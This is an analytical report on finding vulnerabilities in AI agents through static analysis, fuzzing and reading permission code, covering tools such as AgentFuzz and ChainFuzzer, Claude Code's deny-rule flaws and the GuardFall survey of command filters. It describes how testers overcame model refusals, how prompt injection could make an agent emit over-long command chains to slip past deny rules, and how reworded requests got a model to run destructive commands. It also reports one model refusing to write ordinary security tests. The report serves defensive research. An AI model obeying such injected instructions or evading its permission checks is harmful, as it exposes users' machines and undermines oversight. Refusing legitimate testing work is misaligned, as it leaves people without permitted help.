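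The researchers collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they couldn't find the fix and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. For each of the remaining 446, they retrieved the version of the affected files from just before the fix. They wrote the rules using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April, then tested the finished rules once on the 217 later ones.

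Semgrep's roughly 2,800 existing rules detected 47 of the 217 (21.7%). ClawAudit's rules raised Semgrep's recall to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% (30) to 75.1% (163). Recall on the advisories used to write the rules was about the same, at 65.5% for Semgrep and 79.0% for CodeQL, so the rules weren't simply tailored to the cases the researchers had already seen.

The gains were largest for flaws with a recognisable form. In 15 of the 446 advisories, OpenClaw followed a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to a file it shouldn't have touched. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of these, and ClawAudit's detected 13. CodeQL did better than Semgrep on flaws that let users get around access rules (81% against 58%), because its queries can recognise a check elsewhere in the same function.

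Semgrep and CodeQL both did badly on incomplete lists of forbidden values, detecting 37.5% and 50% respectively. Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names had this weakness. The code that applies such a list can look correct, and an analyser can't detect a missing entry unless someone has specified what the list should contain.

### How much work the alerts create

Zhang and colleagues ran ClawAudit on a complete copy of OpenClaw from 5 June 2026 to learn what a developer would face in practice. The copy had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep produced 3,473 alerts outside test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 alerts from each tool and judged three from each to be real, a precision of 12%.

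At that rate, a developer must read about eight alerts to find one that is real. The researchers don't report how long the reading took. If each alert took ten minutes, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks to read the Semgrep alerts alone.

The 12% figure is uncertain and may be too high. Even in a random sample of 50 alerts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The researchers also spread their sample across the different rules, which tends to over-represent rules that are rarely triggered. All six real alerts came from narrow rules, such as one for a sandbox that is off by default, rather than from the broad rules that produced the most alerts. If the sample did favour narrow rules, precision across the full list would be lower than 12%. The researchers also counted an alert as real if the code matched the pattern that the rule describes,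 whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

Most of the false alarms came from shortcuts in the rules. ClawAudit often treats a variable as attacker-controlled because of its name, but many variables with such names in OpenClaw hold trusted settings. The rules also look for safety checks within a single function, but developers often put them in a separate helper.

Full data-flow analysis could avoid some of these errors, but it was slow on a program of this size. CodeQL didn't finish 21 of its 104 standard queries within four hours each, including those for command injection and requests to internal addresses. The researchers suggest relying on the narrow rules first and using the broad ones only with deeper analysis.

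The scan is still useful despite its low precision. Even at 12%, about 400 of the 3,473 Semgrep alerts would point to code that matches a dangerous pattern, and a tester without access to the code would have no such alerts to work from. But anyone comparing scanners should also count the hours spent checking alerts. A team that can check only 100 alerts is better off with a short list from a few precise rules than with ClawAudit's full output.

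### Whether the results carry over

The published error rates come from tests by each tool's own developers, and the tests measured different things.

| Tool | Tested on | Recall | Precision | What counted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | Unknown | 86.3% (44 of 51 chains) | The researchers could make the chain execute their code |
| AgentFlow | A sample from 5,399 projects | Unknown | 73% (73 of 100 findings) | Two researchers agreed after reading the code |
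| Agent Audit | 22 samples | 95.2% (40 of 42 flaws) | 87.0% (40 of 46 reports) | The report matched a flaw that experts had marked |
| ClawAudit with Semgrep | 217 advisories; OpenClaw's full code | 66.8% | 12% (3 of 25 alerts) | The code matched the rule's pattern |
| ClawAudit with CodeQL | 217 advisories; OpenClaw's full code | 75.1% | 12% (3 of 25 alerts) | The code matched the rule's pattern |

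LLMSmith's precision is the most convincing of these, because the researchers made the chains work. The table's figures for Agent Audit and ClawAudit aren't directly comparable, although the first is seven times the second. Agent Audit's comes from 22 samples that its developers selected, and ClawAudit's comes from a large program in which most code is harmless.

In an outside test of Agent Audit, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026, *AgentLens*) ran it on two well-known open-source programs, Langflow and Aider, and checked its reports by hand. None of its reports on Langflow was a real vulnerability, although the researchers' own tool found 11. In Aider, Agent Audit found three real vulnerabilities and reported many false positives, while the researchers' tool found eight real vulnerabilities. Some of Agent Audit's false positives were dummy keys in test files, even though it is supposed to lower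 its confidence in findings from such files.

Lv and colleagues had an interest in the result, since they were presenting a competing tool. They also don't report the number of false positives, so Agent Audit's precision on Aider is unknown. Even so, the result is far below what Agent Audit's developers reported. On artificial test files, they reported recall of 100% and precision of 98.5%. The tool found 95% of the flaws in their benchmark, but none of at least 11 in Aider, a real program. Its results got worse as the code moved further from what its developers had written or selected. This is a common problem with small benchmarks, because the people who choose the samples also know which patterns their rules cover. LLMSmith has also been tested by outsiders, when AgentFuzz's developers compared it with their own tool.

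ClawAudit's split by date guards against this problem better than Agent Audit's benchmark does, since nobody could fit the rules to advisories that didn't exist yet. One of its other weaknesses is that an advisory counts as found if ClawAudit raises any alert in any file that the fix changed, even if the alert concerns something else. The researchers chose this standard because developers often repair a flaw some distance from the faulty line.

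In the full scan, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised about one alert for every five files, so a fix that changed several files could easily include one with an unrelated alert. Such coincidences favour whichever rule set raises more alerts. On OpenClaw's full code, the standard CodeQL queries that finished produced 216 alerts, while CodeQL with ClawAudit produced 3,756, so part of ClawAudit's higher recall may come from the number of its alerts. Also running the rules on the repaired files would show how many alerts were related to the flaw, but the benchmark contains no repaired or harmless files.

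A benchmark of known advisories also can't show what share of unknown flaws a tool would find. The 217 advisories include only flaws that somebody noticed and reported and the maintainers accepted. If people tend to notice flaws with a familiar form, such as a missing path check, the benchmark will contain too many of the cases that rules handle well. Recall among unreported flaws could then be much lower than 67% or 75%. The test supports only the narrower claim that rules based on OpenClaw's past advisories point to many of the files involved in its next ones.

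Results also may not carry over from one programming language to another. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyser detected both of the deliberately vulnerable servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it couldn't parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven. AgentFlow handles only Python, and Agent Audit only runs a simple text search on JavaScript and TypeScript. ClawAudit covers only JavaScript and TypeScript. Its developers expect many of its rules to work on other local agents with a similar design but have tested them only on OpenClaw.

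## How does the code guide automated testing of a running agent?

A program can test an agent by running it many times and watching what it does. This shows which of a static analyser's alerts an attacker could exploit. Choosing the tests is hard because an agent accepts any sentence as input, and almost none lead to a vulnerable line of code. The source code narrows the choice by showing where the dangerous operations are and which tools lead to them.

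### From random inputs to chosen targets

Fuzzing starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds. A fuzzer makes small changes to them, runs the program on the results and watches for faults. The simplest fuzzers do this without using feedback from earlier runs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach a new branch and builds further tests from them, so it gradually reaches parts of the program that the seeds missed.

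Coverage is a good guide for testing a single tool, where the code alone determines what happens. When Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu for longer on 34 MCP servers, 73% of the tools reached 90% of their final coverage within the first minute. One minute per tool was also enough to find 231 of the 253 verified vulnerabilities. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes.

Code coverage is much less informative about a whole agent. *VeriGrey* gives the example of a tool that reads a file and one that writes a file. The agent's own code runs in much the same way for both, although their effects are very different. Because the difference lies in which tool the model chooses, VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead of the branches executed.

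Directed fuzzing tries to reach particular places in the code rather than cover all of it. *SeedSmith* (2026) explains that these targets may be sinks that a static analyser has flagged. The fuzzer uses a map of the program's branches and calls to estimate how close each test came to the target, then mostly runs variations of the closest tests. For the online shop's support agent, the target would be the line where `run_query` sends text to the database. A test that made the agent call `look_up_orders` would score better than one that produced only a chat reply.

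This method needs an accurate map of the links between functions. If a link is missing, the fuzzer can't measure the distance across the gap. Agents have many of these gaps, such as the missing link to `look_up_orders`, so a directed fuzzer for agents needs another way to judge how promising a test is.

### What AgentFuzz takes from the code

Liu and colleagues describe AgentFuzz as the first fuzzer for taint-style vulnerabilities in agents. Nearly every step relies on the source code.

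AgentFuzz starts from a list of functions that can run code or system commands, query a database, send a network request or fill in a template. It finds every place the agent calls one and traces backwards through the functions that lead there. In the shop's program, it would trace from the database library to `run_query` and then to `look_up_orders`, where it would stop.

The names in the code help in writing requests that reach a particular tool. Developers usually name a tool after what it does, and the agent's model relies on such names when choosing a tool. A language model used for testing can therefore guess from `look_up_orders` that the tool deals with customers' orders, and write an ordinary request that should make the agent use it. Without the code, a fuzzer might lack the information that the tool exists or that it leads to a database query.

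AgentFuzz then sends the request and records which functions run. Where the map allows, it measures how close the agent came to the sink. A language model also rates how similar in meaning the functions that ran are to the intended ones. A test that makes the shop's agent look up invoices instead of orders has missed, but it is a better starting point than one that makes the agent look up opening hours. Distance alone might not separate the two.

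AgentFuzz also uses the record to decide what to change. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the test value, AgentFuzz adjusts the value to satisfy the condition. Monitoring code inside the agent detects whether a test value reaches the sink, so AgentFuzz doesn't have to rely on the model's account of what happened.

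### Results on 20 agents

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service. Both the agents and AgentFuzz used GPT-4o. The researchers found 828 sink locations and allowed five minutes of testing for each. AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed all 34 by hand. Thirteen let an attacker run code, and five let an attacker run system commands. Ten involved requests to internal addresses, four database queries, and two templates.

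AgentFuzz uses harmless test values, and a model that passes these on might still refuse a plainly malicious one. The researchers therefore checked whether real attacks would work, and they did for all 34 vulnerabilities. Half of the vulnerabilities could be exploited without getting around any safeguards. In 14 cases the researchers had to overcome a refusal by the model or an instruction in its prompt, and in five they had to get around restrictions on what the code could do. TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, had both an instruction to reject risky requests and restrictions on its code, but neither stopped the attack.

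On the same 20 agents, the static analyser LLMSmith produced 10 true reports and 332 false ones, a precision of 2.9%. Its developers had measured 86.3% on 11 frameworks. Many of the false reports concerned sinks that a user can't influence. Others came from wrong links in LLMSmith's call graph or from sanitisers that it didn't recognise. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) later reported that 98.5% of LLMSmith's reports on four newer agents were false.

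AgentFuzz had no false reports, mainly because it ran the agents. Its own static step also found few real flaws, only 34 among 828 locations (4.1%), but AgentFuzz then dropped every location where no test succeeded. The comparison counted each of LLMSmith's call chains as a report, without similar testing to remove the bad ones.

LLMSmith also missed 25 of the 35 flaws in the comparison, but running the agents explains only part of the difference. It missed 16 because its list of sinks contains only three functions, none of which sends network requests or queries databases. A longer list might have raised the number of flaws it found from 10 to as many as 26. The other nine misses involved indirect calls that its static analysis couldn't follow, and these are better evidence for testing a running agent.

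### Which information from the code mattered most?

Liu and colleagues removed one part of AgentFuzz at a time and repeated the test.

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Rates tests by distance in the code, ignoring meaning | 27 |
| Picks the next test to vary at random | 26 |
| Uses only its first requests, without changing them | 25 |
| Starts from generic requests | 19 |

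Replacing the code-based requests with generic ones from LLMSmith and existing vulnerability scanners caused the largest drop, from 34 vulnerabilities found to 19. AgentFuzz still found 25 when it used the code-based requests without ever changing them, so those requests account for most of its success. The results for the other three versions are too close to rank, since the paper gives only one count for each and an agent can behave differently from run to run.

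The version of AgentFuzz that made 19 finds started from generic requests but still used the code in every other way. It aimed at each of the 828 listed locations in turn, rated its tests using execution traces, reworded them using call chains, and could see inside the program when a value reached a sink. Its result therefore doesn't show how many a black-box tester would have found. A tester without any of this information might have found fewer than 19, but could also have written better opening requests than the generic ones, for instance after asking the agent what tools it has. The drop from 34 to 19 measures the value of using the code to write opening requests when the other uses are already in place.

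*VIPER-MCP* reports a similar experiment on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. Its combination of static analysis and tests with a running agent succeeded on 120 of them, but on only 85 without the step that identifies which tool contains the suspicious code. Any client can see a server's list of tools, so the code's contribution here was to show which of them to target.

VeriGrey looks for successful prompt injections instead of coding errors. It was tested with and without execution traces, using GPT-4.1 on a benchmark of simulated email, messaging, travel and banking agents. VeriGrey got the agents to carry out 70.7% of the attacker's tasks with the traces and 59.6% without them. On the hardest tasks, removing the traces halved the success rate, from 43.3% to 21.6%. These tasks usually take more steps, so a record of partial progress is more useful.

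### How many flaws did the fuzzers miss?

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 flaws, a recall of 97%. However, the list of 35 came almost entirely from AgentFuzz's own results. The paper describes it as the combined finds of AgentFuzz and LLMSmith, but AgentFuzz had also found all ten of LLMSmith's flaws. The remaining flaw probably came from a manual check, although the paper doesn't say so. Any flaw that both tools and the check missed was left off the list, so it could not lower the recall.

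The manual check is more informative. AgentFuzz had reported nothing at 794 of the 828 locations, and the researchers read the code at a random 83 of these. At 78 of them, a user couldn't influence the sink. At four, strict input checks made the sink safe. The last was a real vulnerability in the agent Devika, which stores the harmful text and passes it to the sink only during a second exchange. AgentFuzz missed it because it looks only for flaws that a single request can trigger.

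The following estimate is based on that sample and does not appear in the paper. If one in 83 of the unreported locations is vulnerable, the 794 locations contain about ten missed flaws (794 ÷ 83 ≈ 9.6). AgentFuzz would then have found 34 of about 44 flaws, a recall of 78%.

Because the estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from one missed flaw to about 50, or a recall between roughly 40% and 97%. The published figure is therefore the best case. It is correct only if the 794 locations held a single missed flaw and the sample happened to include that flaw, when the chance of including it was about one in ten. The calculation also covers only the kinds of sink on AgentFuzz's list.

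Lv and colleagues ran AgentFuzz and their own tool, AgentLens, on Langflow. AgentFuzz found three vulnerabilities, as many as Liu and colleagues had reported there, and AgentLens found 11. Some of the vulnerabilities AgentLens found were outside AgentFuzz's scope, because AgentLens covers more kinds of flaw and spreads its tests over several messages.

AgentFuzz found no vulnerabilities in Aider. It traced 171 call chains to 44 sinks, and the researchers excluded chains that played no part in Aider's normal work. AgentFuzz wrote 30 requests for the remaining chains, but none reached a sink. The method may not suit Aider well because Aider's model has no tools to call, so a request worded to make the model choose a certain tool would have little effect.

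*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* tested AgentFuzz on four agents that support skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load for particular tasks. AgentFuzz found none of 20 verified vulnerabilities in 57 hours. It made about 2,425 attempts on 674 groups of sinks, or fewer than four per group. AgentFuzz was developed before these agents supported skills and has no special method for testing skills.

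Both tests come from developers of competing tools, but the results still suggest that AgentFuzz's recall on its original 20 agents doesn't carry over to agents with a different design.

Other tools' recall figures need the same scrutiny. VIPER-MCP found the vulnerabilities in 120 of 130 servers, a recall of 92%, but 67 of those servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already discovered their vulnerabilities. Its ten misses all involved classes of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they were presumably among the other 63 servers, where its recall would be 84% (53 of 63).

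In a test on 20 public vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15, a recall of 75%, with no false reports. The training data for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind AgentLens, might have included descriptions of these flaws. But in three attempts without AgentLens, the model found none, two and two of them, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the result. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many flaws remain undiscovered in the five agents they examined most closely.

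### Flaws that involve several tools

Some dangers appear only when an agent combines tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the agent's machine.

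ChainFuzzer, a testing program, reads the code of each tool to find those whose inputs can reach a sink. It then looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, directly or through a file or database. This produces many sequences of tools, and a language model discards those that no realistic task would involve. For each remaining sequence, ChainFuzzer asks the agent to do a task that requires it, compares the tools the agent calls with the intended ones, and revises the request until the agent follows the sequence reliably. It then tests whether a hostile value can reach the sink.

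The researchers tested 20 open-source applications with 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They found 199 tools with a reachable sink and 2,388 plausible sequences. ChainFuzzer got the agents to follow 2,213 of these sequences five times in a row. It reported 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool, in 19 of the applications. The hostile value came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in the other 140.

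In a sample of 200 sequences, the agents followed the intended sequence in 27% of runs with the first version of the request, and in 95% after ChainFuzzer used the execution traces to revise the requests.

AgentFuzz found only 34 vulnerabilities in 20 agents, 13 of which ChainFuzzer also tested. The agents' versions and models differed between the two tests, but the way ChainFuzzer counts may explain much of the gap. Its 365 vulnerabilities end in just 199 tools, so many of them share a tool, and repairing one tool might remove several vulnerabilities from the list. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether two findings were distinct. Ananto and colleagues counted each faulty piece of code only once.

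The count may also include tools that were working as intended. Wu and colleagues count a command injection when a value the attacker influenced reaches the function that runs commands, but a tool designed to run commands always passes its input to that function. VIPER-MCP's developers explicitly excluded tools designed to run commands or code, but Wu and colleagues mention no such exclusion. Command and code injections make up 200 of the 365 vulnerabilities.

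Some of those 200 may still be dangerous, especially where the value came from a web page. The fix might then be a permission check or a sandbox, since the tool has to be able to run commands. Wu and colleagues report no CVEs or confirmations from developers, so it is harder to tell how many of the 365 are flaws. AgentFuzz found fewer vulnerabilities, but they have more outside support, with 23 CVE numbers for the 34 it found.

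Wu and colleagues also did not run AgentFuzz or any other existing tool for comparison, only reduced versions of ChainFuzzer. ChainFuzzer found 132 vulnerabilities when it couldn't vary its test values, 96 when it couldn't revise its requests, and 63 when it couldn't follow data from one tool to another. As expected, the last figure matches the number of vulnerabilities that need only one tool. Their conclusion that single-tool testing misses most vulnerabilities therefore depends on how ChainFuzzer counts the ones that need several.

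The researchers also measured how much the model's guardrails interfered with testing. They ran 500 trials on 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities using the original test values, and 18.2% of the trials triggered the flaw. When ChainFuzzer varied the form of the values, the rate rose to 88.6%. The second figure is probably too high for flaws in general, because the sample contained only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already triggered.

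### What running the agent adds, and what it costs

A successful test shows that the model chose the tool and passed on the value, and that no check stopped the value on the way. Static analysis leaves these points open. VIPER-MCP reports that models often rewrite a hostile value into a harmless one before they call the tool. A static analyser that assumes the value arrives unchanged can't predict this.

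A failed test is much less conclusive than a successful one, since another model or a better-worded request might still get the value through. AgentFuzz also sends its tests through the agent's normal input, so it would not find a flaw such as Ruflo's missing login.

Published costs are modest for a single agent, but they rise quickly in large surveys.

| Tool | Tested on | Average time for each | Average tokens for each |
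|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 3.5 hours | 0.69 million |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 applications | 3.4 hours | 6.04 million |
| AgentLens | 5 agents | 40 minutes | Not reported |
| VIPER-MCP | 500 MCP servers | 15 minutes | Not reported |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. AgentFuzz's tokens cost at most $6.90 per agent at January 2025 prices. ChainFuzzer used almost nine times as many tokens per application and made an average of 11,800 tool calls in each. It found about 3.0 vulnerabilities per million tokens by its own count, compared with about 2.5 for AgentFuzz.

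Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz took an average of 122 minutes to discover a vulnerability. This is the total time of 69 hours divided by the 34 vulnerabilities found, so it doesn't show how long a typical one took to find. The total matches the five-minute limit per location multiplied by the 828 locations, so ruling out more locations by static analysis would reduce it almost in proportion.

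VIPER-MCP's timings also show why it makes sense to analyse the code first. Static analysis took an average of 83 seconds per server, while tests with a running agent took 813 seconds. At the overall average of 926 seconds, one machine would need about 14 months to process all 39,884 repositories in the main survey.

A person who spent ten minutes on each of LLMSmith's 342 reports would need 57 hours to check them all. AgentFuzz took 69 hours on the same agents, but a computer did most of the work, and machine time may be cheaper than a person's time.

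People still have to set up the tests. Liu and colleagues added monitoring code to each agent by hand and specified where AgentFuzz should send its requests. VIPER-MCP automates more of this, but it must start each server in an isolated environment, which may not work if the server depends on an outside service. Wu and colleagues note that network restrictions or missing credentials can also hide flaws that exist in normal use.

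The choice of model for writing and judging the tests also matters, because a model may refuse to help with security testing. The VIPER-MCP paper compares five models in this role on the 130 vulnerable servers. With GPT-5.4-mini, VIPER-MCP triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model ran the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered them in at most two, because Haiku refused to write the tests.

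## What do testers learn by reading filters and permission checks?

For five of the 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found, an attacker had to bypass restrictions that developers had placed on the agent's code, and this was possible in all five cases. Such restrictions are ordinary code, so a tester who has the source can see exactly when a filter or permission check blocks an action and when it stops checking. The tester can also run the check by itself on as many inputs as needed, without waiting for a model to produce them.

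### Allow, ask and deny rules

In Claude Code, users control the agent's actions with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action run without approval, an ask rule makes the program request approval each time, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

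The scaffolding, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the scaffolding permits. If a deny rule covers a whole tool, the scaffolding removes that tool from the model's list. If the rule covers only some uses of a tool, such as deleting files with the shell (the program that runs typed commands), the model can still make the call, and the scaffolding has to recognise it as forbidden. This is the hard part, because many different commands can make a shell do the same thing.

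A rule may also cover only one of several routes to the same file. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or a shell command, and a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also applies to the common shell commands for reading files, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

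### Three ways a check can go wrong

A filter may interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, because the filter examines the text the model wrote, while the shell rewrites parts of that text before running it. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes such an error in Claude Code. The program misparsed some shell commands and treated them as read-only, so an attacker who could add text to the model's input could run their own code. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.93. A tester with the source can look for such errors by comparing the filter's parsing rules with the shell's documented behaviour.

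Even a filter that parses commands correctly can allow dangerous ones if its list of safe commands is too broad. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* reports that before version 1.0.4, Claude Code's list was so broad that an attacker could get the agent to read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user.

A permission check can also fail if it compares only the name of a symbolic link with the deny rules, because the link may lead to a forbidden file. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) describes this flaw in Claude Code, published in October 2025 as CVE-2025-59829 and fixed in version 1.0.120. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described nearly the same flaw, fixed in version 2.1.7, so the first repair had probably missed at least one route to the file. The flaws have severity scores of 2.3 and 7.5 out of 10, respectively, but the scores come from different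 versions of the scale.

The error recurred in new places. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in version 2.1.89 for allow rules that had checked only the requested path and not the file a link pointed to. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule that named a folder through a link didn't protect the folder under its real name. A related flaw didn't involve links. Ishikawa (2026) explains in *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* that a rule allowing edits in one folder also approved edits in any folder with the same name elsewhere in the project.

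People who approve actions can make the same mistake as the code. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) mentions later research in which a user approved a file copy that looked harmless, but a symbolic link redirected the copy into the agent's own configuration.

Finally, a check may fail open when its input is too complex. Any check can run out of time or meet a command it can't parse, and the program then needs a default. It fails closed if it blocks the command and fails open if it allows it. Asking the user is between the two. Asking is cautious when no rule covers the command, but if the user has already forbidden it, asking gives somebody a chance to approve a command that should have been blocked. Claude Code had this flaw in March 2026.

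### The leak and the limit on checking

Companies that publish closed-source programs usually scramble the code first. A source map is a debugging file that reverses the scrambling. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included one in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

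The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X, and copies spread within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported a total of nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the version and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach."

On 2 April, Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, reported a flaw in the leaked code. When the model issues a chain of shell commands, Claude Code splits the chain and checks each part against the user's rules. If a chain had more than 50 parts, Claude Code skipped these checks and prompted the user to approve the whole chain. A command prohibited by a deny rule could therefore run if the user approved the chain.

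The developers explained in the code that they had capped the number of parts at fifty because checking long chains had frozen the interface. They wrote in a comment, "Fifty is generous: legitimate user commands don't split that wide." They also described asking the user as a safe default, because the program can't prove that a command over the limit is harmless.

The comment is based on the assumption that people write the commands. In an agent, the model writes them, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it write a chain of commands far longer than anyone would type, with the forbidden command near the end. Adversa could have found the limit by testing from outside, but it learned from the comment which assumption to attack.

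Adversa found a second parser in the same code. It checked deny rules before falling back to asking the user, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public version. An outside tester could not have learned from the product's behaviour that a better check already existed.

Some of Adversa's claims go further than its evidence. The report's title attributes the flaw to checks that "cost too many tokens", but the internal ticket that Adversa cites concerns a frozen interface, and ordinary code can compare a command with a list of rules without a model. Adversa also writes that the user gets no warning, but the prompt in its demonstration showed a message that the command had too many parts to check individually. The message didn't mention that a deny rule applied.

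Adversa adds that automated runs approve such prompts by themselves, which would remove the last barrier, but whether they do depends on the settings. When Ishikawa ran version 2.1.214 with nobody present to answer, the program did not carry out a file edit that needed approval. The test used a later version and a different tool, so Adversa's claim about March could still be true.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes Adversa as saying that the model itself refused some obviously malicious requests during testing. Adversa gave no figures, and it argued that instructions resembling routine work might get past the model too. A tester who only talked to the agent could have seen those refusals and concluded that the deny rules worked.

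It is unclear when Anthropic fixed the flaw. On 4 April, Adversa added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed it in version 2.1.90. The changelog dates that version to 1 April, a day before Adversa's report. It contains the phrase Adversa cites, about a repair for deny rules that weakened when parsing failed, but under PowerShell, a Windows shell. Adversa's finding concerned Bash, the usual shell on Linux. Version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, repaired another case in which Bash deny rules turned into prompts.

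According to Anthropic's current documentation, a deny rule applies when any part of a chain of commands matches it, so the flaw appears to be fixed. The main evidence that version 2.1.90 fixed it is a cautiously worded note from Adversa.

### Did the leak make the difference?

Adversa published the flaw two days after the leak, with help from an AI agent it had built for security research. The case shows that a capable team with readable source could find a serious error in a permission check very quickly. It doesn't show how long the same team would have needed without the source, so we can't tell whether the flaw was found because of the leak.

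Outsiders had found errors in the same permission system before the leak. Both symbolic-link flaws, the misparsed commands and the overly broad list of safe commands were already public. None of the four entries describes how the flaw was found, so they can't be counted as black-box discoveries. The leak made the code much easier to read, but a patient tester could already have inspected it despite the scrambling, because Claude Code shipped as bundled JavaScript until version 2.1.113 on 17 April. BeyondMachines reports that an earlier version had also exposed a source map in February 2025.

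A tester without the source could also have found this particular limit, because the program showed a message about too many parts whenever the agent attempted a long enough chain. But a tester who shared the developers' assumption would have had no reason to try a chain that long.

The leak also attracted wide attention. Shou's post had 28.8 million views by the time The Hacker News reported on it, and reports of other flaws soon followed. BeyondMachines described command injection flaws found after the leak, and Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* reported three vulnerabilities. So much publicity would probably have led to more reports even if the source code had helped little, because more people were looking for flaws. Later fixes can't be attributed to the leak without further evidence either, since the changelog contains permission fixes from before it, including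 one on 25 March for a startup option that bypassed an organisation's restrictions on MCP servers.

There is no control group. A fair comparison would give equally skilled teams the same version and the same amount of time, but only some of them the source code. One vulnerability found after a leak isn't enough to separate the effect of seeing the code from those of skill, publicity and luck.

### The GuardFall survey

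Adversa AI later examined command filters in open-source agents in *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026. The study began with a flaw in Hermes Agent, whose filter compared commands with 30 forbidden patterns. Adversa then added ten of the most popular open-source agents that write software or operate a computer, ranked by GitHub stars and community activity. All of them could run shell commands by default.

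Adversa asked whether an attacker who controls text that an agent reads could get the agent to run a destructive command without triggering its command filter. To test each filter separately from the model, the researchers found it in the agent's code and wrote a small program that called its matching function on test commands. Where the filter failed, Adversa ran the whole agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked whether a command had altered a marker file.

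Ten of the 11 agents failed, but for different reasons.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the command's raw text with forbidden patterns | Hermes Agent, opencode, Goose | Mostly ineffective: opencode let through 16 of 16 test commands and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into parts before comparing | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | Cline let through 2 of 13 and Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
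| No command filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once commands run automatically |
| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The user's machine is safe by default but exposed in local mode |
| Interprets the command much as the shell would, and asks when unsure | Continue | None of 21 test commands ran without approval |

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a flaw that lets attackers bypass command filters, but Adversa bypassed a filter in only five of the ten. Of the other five, three had no filter, and two had a container that protected the user's machine unless someone turned it off. Adversa chose ten of the 11 agents for their popularity, and nine of those failed. It included the other, Hermes Agent, because it already knew that agent's filter failed.

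Not every test applied to every agent, so the number of test commands varies and small differences between agents mean little. Comparing configurations of the same agent is more informative. Cline let through 8 of 13 commands when it used only a list of forbidden commands, and 2 of the same 13 when it used a list of allowed commands too. Microsoft's fix for Semantic Kernel also relied on a list of what is allowed.

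Continue, a coding assistant, checks a shell command in several steps before running it. It first splits the command as the shell would, and asks the user for approval if the meaning depends on a value that only the shell will fill in. It then evaluates any nested command and never treats the outer command more leniently than the inner one. It also asks for approval if the command passes its output to a program that would run that output as code. Finally, it blocks any command that matches a list of highly destructive operations, regardless of the user's settings.

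Adversa acknowledges that Continue's filter still misjudges some commands. In the editor version's default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. In the command-line version with automatic approval, it stopped only the six on its blocked list, and the other 18 ran or would have run. So most of Continue's success depended on a person being there to answer its approval requests.

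Adversa counted a request for approval as a success for Continue but as a failure for Claude Code. The cases differ because the Claude Code user had set a deny rule and was entitled to a refusal. Elsewhere in *GuardFall*, Adversa argues that human approval is not a dependable defence, yet the best result in its survey relies on human approval.

Besides a weak filter, an attack needs a model that complies and commands that run without approval or outside the sandbox. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* stresses these two conditions, which Adversa itself sets out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused a direct request for a destructive command but often complied when the request looked like part of a routine task. In one test it recognised an injected instruction and carried out only a harmless search, then obeyed a reworded version. Adversa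 tested only this model, and others might do better or worse.

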